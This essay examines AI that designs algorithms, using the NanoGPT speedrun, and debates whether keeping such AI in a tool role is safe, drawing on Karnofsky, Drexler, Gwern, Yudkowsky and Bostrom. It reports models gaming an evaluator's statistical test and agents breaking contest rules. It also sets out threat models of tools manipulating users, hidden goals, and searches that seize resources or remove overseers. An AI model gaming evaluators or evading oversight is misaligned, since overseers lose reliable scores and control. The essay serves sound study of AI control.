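# AI that designs algorithms: a route to AGI, and the safety of keeping such AI in a tool role

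## What it means for AI to design algorithms, and for an AI to be a tool

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a computer to carry out. Until recently, people designed nearly all algorithms, including the ones that produce artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems now do part of this work by writing candidate programs, testing them and building on the ones that score best. Some researchers expect this to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They reason that an AI that improves the algorithms behind AI helps build its own successors. Some also hold that the process can be safe if the AI stays in a tool role, in which it returns designs, answers or predictions, and people or fixed programs decide what to do with them. The alternative is an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out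 its own actions.

### A contest to train a small language model

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, illustrates most of these terms. Contestants compete to train a small language model in the least time.

A language model is a program that estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its estimates depend on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Each training step runs the model on a batch of text, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The speedrun's model has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

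*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to train a model to a loss of 3.28 in the least time, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The loss is measured on a held-out portion of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Since e^3.28 is about 26.6, a model at the target is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones.

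The first entry took 45 minutes. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records from 36 contributors by March 2026, the latest at 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). In May 2026 three Yale students cut the time to 81.2 seconds. Their write-up, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), is an unusually frank account of such a search.

The students took ideas from recent papers, the leaderboard of another contest, and research sessions with two language models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They put each idea into its own copy of the training script, ran it once, and dropped about a third of the ideas after that run. They typically ran each remaining idea eight times, because the final loss varies by about 0.0014 between runs by chance, so they couldn't distinguish a small gain from luck with a single run. Most of those ideas failed too. Stopping the training 30 steps early saved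 1.64 seconds on the students' machine but left the loss at 3.283, just above the limit. A small change to attention, the part of the model that lets each token draw on earlier ones, finally worked. The students added 36 parameters, set during training, that control how much redundant information to remove from attention's output. This lowered the loss enough to allow the shorter run, for a net saving of about half a second.

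The evaluator is the program that runs a proposed algorithm and scores it. In the speedrun, it trains the model, times the run and checks the loss. The search loop is the cycle of proposing algorithms, scoring them and building on the best. In the students' project, people ran this loop by hand. Zhao and colleagues automated it with a scaffold, which is ordinary code that determines when to call a model and what to do with its output. Their scaffold keeps a tree of versions of the training script. At each step, it picks either the fastest version so far or, some of the time, a broken one to repair. It then uses a language model to edit the script, runs the edited version and uses a model to summarise what happened.

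### Faster code, new training rules and better searches

A search loop in this contest can look for three quite different things.

One kind of improvement is faster code for a calculation that training already does. The small programs that run these calculations on the chip are called kernels. Two of the records that METR examined came from AI systems that improved a kernel: Aster improved how one reads memory, and Locus fused one's separate operations. Such changes make training faster without changing the learning method.

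A search can also look for a new training rule, which is a way of turning errors into changes in the parameters. The simplest rule is θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is the parameters, g is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η is a small number that sets the step size. Muon, which contestants introduced in the third record, adds a stage for parameters that form a matrix. A raw update to a matrix tends to be large in a few directions and very small in the rest. Muon evens this out by applying the formula ax + bx³ + cx⁵ several times to the size x of the update in each direction, with constants that bring both large and small values near 1.

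AI systems now work on this rule too. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect had 18 models work on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. One of them, Kimi K3, built a small numerical test setup to find better values for a, b and c, tried them in real training, and changed its hypothesis when the mathematically cleaner update did worse. This is recognisably research on a training rule, though Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs.

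The remaining target is the search itself. Zhao and colleagues compared five search methods on the same contest with the same number of steps each. The plainest makes many separate attempts and keeps the best; others branch repeatedly from the leading version, with or without time set aside for debugging. To score them, the researchers started every search from a past record and asked how much of the next human improvement it recovered:

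FSR = (t₁ − t′) / (t₁ − t₂)

Here t₁ is the time of the starting record, t₂ the time of the human record that followed, and t′ the time the search reached. If people went from 10 minutes to 8 and the search got to 9, the fraction of speedup recovered (FSR) is 0.5. A search method's score is its average FSR over 19 such tasks. Scoring one method therefore requires many complete searches, each made up of many training runs, which is a large part of why better search methods are harder to find than faster kernels. People designed all five of these search methods. If an AI designed a sixth, it would be improving the process of discovery.

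Writing a faster kernel is object-level work: designing an algorithm for a task. Devising a training rule or a search method is meta-level work, since it means designing the method by which algorithms are learned or found. (A trained model counts as an algorithm here, one that training found and nobody wrote.)

Within the speedrun, every kind of gain feeds back a little, because faster training lets one machine test more ideas. It can finish 32 runs a day at 45 minutes each, and more than a thousand at 81 seconds each. Outside the contest, only better training rules and search methods can feed back on AI progress as a whole. A training rule can apply to any model trained afterwards, including the models that will do the next round of designing, and a search method can apply to any later search, including a search for better search methods. A faster kernel helps only those who do the same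 calculation on the same kind of chip, and if that calculation takes a fifth of the training time, even perfect code can save no more than a fifth. Such savings can still be worthwhile at a large company, and AlphaEvolve, a search system from Google DeepMind, has found some.

At least one speedrun technique, Muon, has carried over to very large models. METR notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted it. METR also warns that training 124 million parameters probably looks very different from training more than 100 billion, so many speedrun tricks may never work on larger models. Little of the contest's progress came from invention. METR estimates that techniques imported from papers and software libraries account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted techniques for 3.0-fold and new inventions for 1.6-fold, which multiply to roughly the 31-fold total. The split is approximate because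 one researcher sorted the records with an AI assistant's help, but it would take a large error to reverse the order.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that such feedback might run away goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In an early version, Good (1962) supposed that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a baby for many times the money, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. He expected explosive development in science once they educated this machine, taught it how it was made and asked it to design a larger and far more economical one.

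The better-known statement is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

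The argument leaves open how much better each machine would be than the last and how long each redesign would take. If every round brought half the gain of the round before, progress would level off. The argument also starts from a machine that already outdoes people at everything. Today, people hope or fear that a system with a narrower skill, improving training algorithms, will come first, and that the improved algorithms will eventually produce general intelligence.

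Researchers now call the feedback recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the methods used to improve AI, so that gains speed up later gains. A speedrun record that falls for two years shows steady optimization, but it would count as recursive only if earlier gains made later ones come faster. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu et al., 2026) surveys the field and makes the same distinction. It reports systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them, but none yet shown to accelerate their own improvement reliably.

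The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge responded to Good's condition about docility in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

### Tools, agents and oracles

Holden Karnofsky thought an AGI could be a tool. He was then helping to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was reviewing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AGI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute assumed every AGI would be an agent, and he used Google Maps to illustrate the alternative. Google Maps plans routes far better than a person does. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. The user can take the route, change the settings and ask again, or ignore it. Nothing in the program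 would lead it to trick anyone into driving a particular way.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent are both first instructed to calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given an existing set of data D. The agent's second instruction is to execute A, while the tool's is to summarise the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions also score well.

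In the speedrun, P would be the time saved, D the logs of earlier runs and A an edit to the training script. A tool reports the edit, the predicted time saving and the next-best edits, while an agent makes the edit and starts the next run. Karnofsky argued that programmers can replace execution with reporting wherever they can separate calculation from execution, as they can in almost all existing software. He held that this applies even to an AI working to improve itself.

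People often confuse a tool in this sense with an oracle, a system built to answer questions. Both produce answers and leave the acting to someone else. In the discussions Karnofsky had read, an oracle was either an agent with its own goals, confined and guarded by humans, or an agent carefully designed to have the goal of being helpful. Both kinds of oracle have goals that their answers could advance. Karnofsky's tool can misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it has no goal that misleading people would serve.

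Commenters on Stuart Armstrong's essay *Tools versus agents* disagreed about whether a tool differs from an oracle. One described a tool as essentially an oracle with the task of proposing plans. Another defended the distinction, arguing that an oracle has the goal of answering questions in general and so has a motive to meddle with things beyond the question it was asked, while a tool only reports which plans score highest.

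Karnofsky's definition of a tool is hard to apply to algorithm design for two reasons, the first of which is data collection. Google Maps can work from the map it has, but a search loop learns by running experiments, and running an experiment is an action. Karnofsky anticipated this problem and suggested that a tool could recommend what data to collect, or choose from a short list of harmless actions that people had fixed in advance. People could also drop particular steps of review once those steps had proved reliable. This answer is sensible, but it makes being a tool a matter of degree.

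The word "calculate" is also hard to apply to language models. A route planner stores its options and their scores where a programmer can read them, but a language model that suggests a training rule contains no such list, and nobody can simply look inside it to check that it has no goals of its own. Karnofsky's "tool" describes how a program works inside, whereas a tool role describes only how tasks are divided between the program and the people around it. An AI with goals of its own could therefore be in a tool role, and one of the main disputes about the role is whether it would still protect anyone in that case.

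### Five questions that place a system

Whether a system that designs algorithms is closer to a tool or an agent depends on who picks the problem, who writes the evaluator, who directs the search, who runs the code and who adopts the result. Work on the speedrun has divided these roles in several ways, in the students' project, the scaffold of Zhao and colleagues, and two experiments by Prime Intellect. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the earlier experiment, in which two coding agents spent about two weeks and 10,000 runs searching for better training rules and ended at 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990.

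| | *modded nanoGPT WR* | Zhao and colleagues | Prime Intellect, two agents | Prime Intellect, 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the problem | People | People | People | People |
| Writes the evaluator | People | People | People | People, who then froze it |
| Directs the search | People, with some ideas from models | Scaffold with fixed rules | Agents, with about 100 human interventions | Agents |
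| Runs the code | People | Scaffold | Agents | Agents, inside a sandbox |
| Adopts the result | People | Scaffold, within the search only | Agents within the search, people beyond it | Fixed program within the search, people beyond it |

In every column, people chose the problem and kept control of the evaluator. Prime Intellect had a practical reason to do so, because some models in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. This is evaluator gaming, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the intended task. For the 18-model experiment, the staff therefore wrote a checking program that the agents could not alter. It trains each claimed record eight times from fixed random starting points and accepts it only if the average loss is below 3.27859, a margin that leaves about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing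 by luck. The agents could access their own working folder, the data and the programming environment, and their only outside connection was to the model's own provider.

The answers can also shift while a system runs. Prime Intellect's system was close to the agent end by design but much less so in use. The company meant its two agents to work alone, but staff stepped in when the agents broke the contest's rules or fixated on one method. One agent, Claude Code, kept stopping to ask for directions, although its instructions told it not to, and sat idle for about 22 hours of its first session.

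Outsiders often cannot answer these questions. The contest's official history credits four records to an AI agent and a human together, and METR could not establish how much the humans had directed the work or how many attempts had failed before. The company Recursive says that its system proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment, validates the result and uses what it learned to choose the next idea (*First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026)). People still set the objective. A safety claim depends on details such as whether anyone reads the code before it runs, and announcements of this kind seldom give them.

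### The two claims

The acceleration claim is that AI that designs algorithms will speed up AI progress enough to bring about AGI, or to bring it much sooner. The safety claim is that keeping such AI in a tool role prevents the harms people fear from agents. These claims are in tension because work slows whenever a person must read, run or approve something, and few people would adopt a tool role that gave up most of the speed.

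Arguments can show what each claim assumes, but they rarely settle whether the assumption is true. A mathematical proof can establish that a safety property follows from stated conditions, but someone must then check that a real system meets them. Growth models base their forecasts on a guess about how hard further improvements are to find, and the forecasts are only as good as that guess. Experiments show what particular systems achieved on problems with a clear score. Records and staff reports from AI developers come closest to showing the real work, but the developers choose what to release. Reports of failures prove that a given harm can happen, and sometimes show how, but not how often.

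## Arguments over whether AI development can be automated without agents

The acceleration claim and the safety claim can both be true only if AI can speed up AI research without an agent in charge. Karnofsky thought this was possible, and the engineer Eric Drexler later described in detail how it might happen. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in response that agents would outcompete tools because they learn better as well as act faster. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, partly because they mean different things by "agent".

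### A self-improvement process that stops

Many of the people Karnofsky was arguing with believed that AGI would come from a program that rewrote its own source code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. Karnofsky rejected both claims. In a passage of his 2012 essay that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, he suggested putting a tool through a self-improvement process that would stop after a set number of rounds or at a set level of intelligence, and would produce a new tool.

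The process could be very simple. An ordinary program uses the current tool to design a better one, builds and tests the new tool, then uses that tool to design the next. After perhaps ten rounds, the program halts and its operators receive the last tool. The program counts the rounds, so none of the tools decides whether to continue. One commenter described a slower version, in which the tool only reports how it would rewrite its own code and people choose whether to make the change.

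Limiting the number of rounds doesn't limit how much can change in each one. If nobody inspects the tools between rounds, the operators have to trust that every new design is still a tool. A design chosen for its high score might well include a part that takes actions, if that raises the score. Inspecting every round would solve this but bring back the delay. Karnofsky didn't work through the trade-off, and said he would elaborate if it became an important point of disagreement.

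He thought it might not because he expected the relevant kind of self-improvement to arrive with AGI or after it, so anyone who had such software would already have an extremely useful tool. The speedrun counts against this ordering, at least for modest improvements, because language models were helping to improve training rules there well before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

### Drexler's services

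*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from the way research is organised and describes a future of "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. A collection of services can have this ability even if no single system in it does, provided that one of the services is developing new services.

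He describes AI research as a set of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. None of these tasks requires competence at everything. A system that designs chips, for example, doesn't need to be able to write a benchmark or run a company.

Drexler then reasons that if AI can automate any set of human tasks, it can automate any task in AI research, and eventually all of them. He expects this to happen piece by piece, with people moving from technical work to describing what they want and judging the results. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the report in *Book Review* (2019), took Drexler to mean that human researchers would still have to put the pieces together. But Drexler describes automation that approaches completeness, with AI progress per unit of human effort rising without any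 obvious limit. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes continuing disagreement between observers who think fully automated AI research is on its way and others who see a mundane extension of existing software.

The whole process of AI development can improve recursively without any program modifying itself. An AI system that builds other AI systems is a product of AI research, so better research leads to better builders, which lead to better research. Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives the example of gradients, which researchers once worked out by hand for each new family of models. Programs such as Theano automated this mathematics, which opened the field to many more people and helped to start the deep learning boom. Theano was not an agent, but it sped up AI research a great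 deal.

In this account, AI research can produce agents but doesn't need them to do the research. Drexler also argues that a system able to turn itself into a superhuman agent would first have to be good at building AI. Its developers could use that skill in their ordinary research before the system had the much broader skills needed to, say, plan a seizure of power. Confining the skill to one self-modifying system would make it harder to test and offer no advantage. Karnofsky had expected the two abilities to arrive in the opposite order, but both concluded that people would have a powerful tool before they faced a dangerous agent.

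Coordination is the hardest part of research to automate without agents, because something has to decide which experiment comes next and what to do when one fails. Drexler argues in the later essay that coordinating tools is just another task. This is true, but a program that spends weeks choosing experiments and acting on their results is an agent by most definitions. Drexler can accept this, because his services include stable agents with bounded tasks. He denies only that research needs a general-purpose agent that rewrites itself and pursues goals out in the world, which is a narrower claim than "no agents" and much easier to defend.

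Drexler also thinks that competition for efficiency will keep the services focused. A component optimised for one bounded task has "no spare time to daydream about world domination", since effort spent on anything else would make it less efficient. This argument works better against wasted effort than against evaluator gaming. The models that gamed Prime Intellect's statistical test were focused on their score and had found an easy way to raise it. Drexler concedes that some combinations of stable components could behave badly in unexpected ways, but he expects developers to find this easier to prevent than confining a self-modifying agent.

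### People outside the research loop

A collection of services would still be slow if a person had to approve every step. Drexler addresses this by distinguishing three kinds of human involvement. Participation means acting inside the research loop, which can slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching information flow, resource use and the abilities of new components, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous.

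In the speedrun, a person who reads every script before it runs is participating, one who sets the target loss is guiding, and one who watches what the agents access and can shut them down is monitoring. Of the three, only the person reading scripts has to delay the next run. Drexler concludes that developers can fully automate the loop while keeping the human roles that matter for safety.

The conclusion depends on separating basic research from applications. The research loop produces and reuses algorithms, training methods and research tools. Outside the loop, developers build products that drive cars or treat patients, usually with a lot of human involvement. A new training rule has no direct effect on the world until someone uses it in a product, so Drexler sees little need for people to intervene in basic research.

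This separation is incomplete, because basic AI research also produces the next model that will do basic AI research. A flaw in one generation could therefore pass to the next without going through an application. Monitors would have to notice it while research continued at full speed. Drexler explicitly leaves aside what they should look for and how they should intervene, and expects later experience and safety research to inform the answers. He shows that oversight need not slow research, but not that this kind of oversight would be enough.

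Competition could also push people to hand over bigger decisions to AI. Drexler accepts that this will happen where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence and financial trading. He thinks strategic decisions are different because they are less urgent, have higher stakes and may involve disagreement about what counts as success. An AI that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could pick one at a glance. Slow planning can also allow for fast responses. For example, US planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it includes the option of an immediate counterstrike. Leaders who gave up their authority would therefore take on more risk for little benefit.

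Tactics and strategy are hard to separate in AI research, because a research programme's direction depends partly on many small choices. The head of a laboratory can spend a month deciding whether to pursue a new kind of model. But the two agents in Prime Intellect's earlier experiment went through about 10,000 runs in two weeks, or one every two minutes, which is too fast for a committee to choose each run. Drexler's argument gives good reason to expect that people will keep choosing the official goals, but less reason to expect that they will control where the research goes.

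### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern expects agents to beat tools because people are slow and because a system that can choose its own actions will learn more.

The point about slowness rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If people account for a fraction h of the time, and AI makes the rest s times faster, then

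overall speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

The speedup can't exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. No improvement to the program could make the whole system more than twice as fast. Similarly, if someone spent two minutes reviewing each 81-second training run in the speedrun, the review would take up about 60% of the cycle, and even instant training would make the cycle only 1.7 times faster.

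People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by about 2007 teams increasingly won because the humans on the other team made mistakes, some as trivial as a mouse slip. The human role shrank to preparing openings.

Amdahl's law is a serious problem for a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because a person considers each answer before anything happens. It is much less of a problem for Drexler's proposal, which already keeps people out of the fast loop. Drexler and Gwern agree that a person shouldn't approve every experiment, but they disagree about what should replace that person.

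A toy problem illustrates Gwern's argument about learning. Suppose a program has to find the cut-off on a line between points labelled "no" and points labelled "yes". If it receives labelled points at random, it needs roughly 1/ε of them to locate the cut-off to within a fraction ε of the line. If it can choose which points to ask about, it can halve the uncertainty each time by picking the middle of the remaining interval, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, that is 10 questions instead of about 1,000 random points.

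Gwern finds similar choices at every level of an AI system. Inside a neural network, attention mechanisms select which parts of the input to work on. During training, a program can choose which examples to use next and how large a step to take. Outside the computer, a system can run experiments and collect new data. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself, explored positions that the records didn't contain, and went from professional to superhuman strength.

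Designing an algorithm is also a series of decisions. A researcher picks the number of layers, monitors training, stops a bad run early and uses the result to choose the next design. Gwern sees no difference in principle between setting the learning rate and choosing the whole architecture, so an AI that learns to make such choices should eventually outperform both human designers and systems that cannot act on what they find.

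There is also a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act and then does just what a tool does. Gwern adds two conditions: the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless, and it must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. He also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers have to choose between systems they can afford to build now.

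*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) takes a similar view. It describes agency as a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent, and points to learning through action in games, driving and programming. It also warns that the same features that make agency useful for learning also make it a distinctive source of risk.

Gwern's argument is strong, but it supports less than the essay's title suggests. The program that finds the cut-off on a line gains an enormous advantage by taking actions, yet it is a few lines of code that follow a fixed rule and stop when they finish. If choosing the next data point makes a program an agent, then agents are very common and most are harmless. The agents that worry people choose their own means towards a distant goal and act on the wider world. Gwern shows that making choices helps learning at many levels, but it doesn't follow that one system should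 make all the choices, or that it needs a goal that outlasts the task.

Gwern and Drexler both cite 2017 work by Barret Zoph and colleagues on automating the design of neural networks. Gwern uses it as an example of how action makes AI more capable. Drexler cites it as a sign that the automation of AI research is accelerating, with no general agent involved. Both readings are reasonable, because the work automates a series of design decisions within one bounded task.

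### What language models changed

Gwern's essay suggests that a system limited to a fixed dataset will fall behind one that can choose its data. But language models gained most of their broad knowledge by predicting text that people had collected for them. Drexler sees this as support for his view that a system can learn a lot without acting.

He has also acknowledged that he didn't foresee these models. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. This weakens his earlier argument that a general agent would be much more complicated to build than a set of services. He now thinks that general agents are more directly within reach than he had thought, and that they are likely to be developed.

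He replies that a general model can still fill a narrow role. Developers can adapt it to a task with further training or instructions, and can use one copy to propose plans and another to criticise them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares this to how institutions handle large projects. Several models propose competing plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, specialised systems carry out the pieces, and monitors report problems. He interprets today's "agentic" products as task-based workflows of this type. *The Open Agency Model* adds that the tasks have limits on time and budget, and that people redirect the work as it goes on. With a single dominant agent, they might have only one chance to set its goals.

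Gwern also changed his mind about the danger that a tool might contain a planner of its own. He had regarded it as mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents after training only on text prediction. A model that has never acted during training can therefore behave like an agent once a scaffold calls it repeatedly and carries out its proposals. This makes the choice between a tool and an agent easy to reverse, because much of the difference now lies in ordinary code around the model, which a developer can rewrite in an afternoon.

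### Necessary, more efficient, or built anyway

People in this debate tend to conflate three questions: whether automated AI research needs agents, whether agents do it more efficiently, and whether people will build agents regardless. Gwern's arguments are mostly about efficiency, but readers often take them to show that agents are necessary. Drexler mostly addresses whether agents are necessary, though he sometimes writes as if his arguments also settled whether people will build them.

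A single clear example could show that agents aren't necessary. It would be a research process directed by a fixed scaffold, which calls models for separate tasks and has no component that carries a goal between tasks. Its discoveries would have to go into later models and speed up later discoveries. Showing that agents are necessary would be harder. If fixed scaffolds kept stalling where agents with the same models and computing power did not, it would seem more likely that agents are needed, but someone might still invent a better scaffold. The most informative cases would be jobs with few past examples and no obvious score, like choosing a new research direction. Alexander noted that people handle unfamiliar problems with common sense drawn from many domains. Drexler agrees that AI will need such broad knowledge, but maintains that a service could have it without being an agent.

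Efficiency is easier to test. Researchers can give the same model, budget and evaluator to a fixed search program and to an agent that chooses its own next step, and some have begun to do so. Gwern expects the agents' advantage to grow as tasks become harder and computing power more plentiful, so testing at several budgets would be more informative than testing at one. A fair comparison would also count the human time on each side. Ignoring how often Prime Intellect's staff stepped in, for example, would make its two agents look more efficient than they were. For fixed programs, the slowdown from waiting for human approval depends on how much of the research cycle the wait takes up, which growth models try to estimate.

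People might build agents even if agents are unnecessary, or even inefficient. Drexler argues in his report that agents offer no compelling value, since services could supply everything people want from them. Alexander wrote that he didn't understand this part, because if tools were less effective, there would surely be pressure to build agents. But Drexler concedes that so many people want to realise the dream of AGI that someone probably will "unless actively prevented". A collection of services that could build any AI system on request could also build a dangerous agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool might even recommend building an agent. If its owner asked for the best plan within their means, the tool would have to consider the owner's most capable resource, which may be the tool itself, running as an agent.

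The evidence so far favours Gwern. One commenter on West's *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to user demand for agents. The same is happening in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. We don't yet know how much authority developers will hand over. The best evidence would be whether they keep human checks that slow them down when a competitor drops its own.

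Replying to people who expected a race to build agents, Karnofsky argued that a programmer reckless enough to release one for the sake of power would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of how to make it safe. He thought the right response was security that stops people from launching unsafe agents. Drexler hopes AI services will help by giving people highly capable advice and security systems before the first general agents appear. That hope depends on the services arriving well before general agents, but Drexler says language models have brought such agents closer than he expected.

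## Arguments over what a tool role prevents

Advocates of tools have claimed that five kinds of protection follow if a developer resists the pressure to build agents and keeps its algorithm-designing AI in a tool role. Each protection depends on a condition.

| Claimed property | How it should protect people | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The AI affects the world only through its output | Engineers have a single channel to guard | The AI has no other channel, and its answers don't manipulate the people who read them |
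| A person can veto any proposal | Nothing happens until someone approves it | The reviewer has the time, knowledge and freedom to refuse |
| People can inspect the output | They notice a harmful proposal before using it | Whatever makes the proposal harmful is visible in it |
| The AI has no standing goal | It has no reason to resist shutdown or gather resources | Training really did produce an AI without such a goal |
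| The AI's work ends when the query ends | Long schemes have no time to develop | Nothing carries over, such as stored notes or a program left running |

The claim about goals rests on the argument that almost any lasting goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of money and computing power, so a system with such a goal has a reason to seek these things. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, Drexler contrasted an agent, which needs something like human desires to operate independently, with a service, which just turns inputs into outputs. Karnofsky was confident enough in this difference to suggest using a tool to make agents safe. In the passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he expected that people could read a tool's reasoning without fear of deliberate deception, and could use the tool to test a proposed goal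 before giving it to an agent.

Engineers can enforce some of the conditions without understanding the AI. They can cut off its network access, add an approval step and shut it down after each query. But whether the AI has a goal depends on what training produced. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is a proposal to use the training method to ensure that it has none. If the AI has a hidden goal, the outside controls still help, but it can pursue that goal through its answers. Even honest answers can do damage. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that owners could use them destructively and that some information is dangerous in itself.

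A tool without goals can also return plans that seem to serve goals of its own. Armstrong points out in *Tools versus agents* that most plans would go better with the AI overseeing them. A search for the best plan will therefore tend to favor plans that bring people back to the AI for more advice, even though the AI has no preference about being used.

### Searching for the wrong thing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He thought a tool sounded safe mainly because people described it in English, and that its safety would look much less certain once someone tried to write the program.

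Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a program in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The program would turn the user's request into a scoring function, score the predicted outcome of every possible action, and report the action with the best score. Yudkowsky objected that the sketch left all the hard parts unexplained: how the program understands what the user wants, how it predicts consequences, how it finds good plans without checking every one, and how it explains those plans.

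Checking every plan is infeasible even for a Rubik's Cube. According to Yudkowsky, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A practical search has to take shortcuts, so its answer depends on both the scoring function and which plans those shortcuts make easy to find.

The explanation is no easier to get right. If the program chooses its words to make the user's beliefs accurate, it may do so by changing the facts. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the program instead chooses its words to produce good results, it may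 say false things that produce them. Yudkowsky concluded that telling an AI only to make suggestions is "just more English".

Some of this argument is dated, because language models usually infer correctly what a user means, which nobody knew how to program in 2012. But a search for better algorithms maximises the evaluator's score, which someone's written formula determines, rather than what the user means, and models have already gamed such scores. Yudkowsky's worry about scoring functions therefore applies to algorithm design almost as he stated it.

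He also doubted that people could check the answers. The only justification for a move by Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, was a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could tell from reading it whether the protein would fold as predicted. Someone could still make the protein and test it, and an evaluator tests algorithms in the same way. Engineers don't need to understand why a training rule works to see that it lowers the loss. But testing is a good substitute for understanding only where the test covers everything people care about.

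Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried to work out exactly what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions, and hadn't got far. His firmer claim was that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He didn't say that human approval is worthless, or that a tool couldn't turn out to be the best design.

### Plans nobody intended

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom agreed that a spreadsheet has no hidden goals, but pointed out that ordinary software often fails to do what its programmers intended. He argued that these failures are tolerable because the software can't do very much, which makes it a bad model for a safe superintelligence.

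Bostrom was thinking of programs that receive a formal definition of success and search for anything that meets it. In one of his examples, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. They gave the search no capacitors, which such circuits normally need. The winning design used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. It met the definition of success, but it would presumably have stopped working if someone had switched off the computers.

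A much more powerful search could return a plan that departs from what people intended in a much more harmful way. If a person carries out the plan without seeing the flaw, the result is much the same as if the AI had done so. This is a serious objection to relying on the human veto, since the person may approve the plan because it meets the stated criterion.

Bostrom's other worry was about the search itself. A sophisticated program may plan how to search, including what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It might then find that the surest way to succeed begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt it. To do this, the program has to be able to act on its plan, and a scaffold that fixes the data, computing power and running time in advance removes most of the opportunity. The agents in Prime Intellect's experiments chose and ran their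 own tests, so they were closer to what Bostrom described than a fixed search program would be.

*Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, questions whether a powerful tool must be a search for outcomes at all. A tool could describe the likely consequences of someone else's plan, choosing its words for accuracy rather than for their effect on the world. One commenter added that some searches are easy to follow. For example, a person can pause a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of rules, and predict its next steps exactly. The commenter thought that only opaque searches, such as those using neural networks, could produce an agent along the way. The searches now used to design algorithms are opaque.

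Bostrom suggested that building an agent on purpose might be safer than letting one emerge from a search. A well-designed agent could keep its values separate from its beliefs, so people would know where to look for its values. Today's neural networks have no separate place for values, whether their developers call them tools or agents.

### Drexler on advice and design

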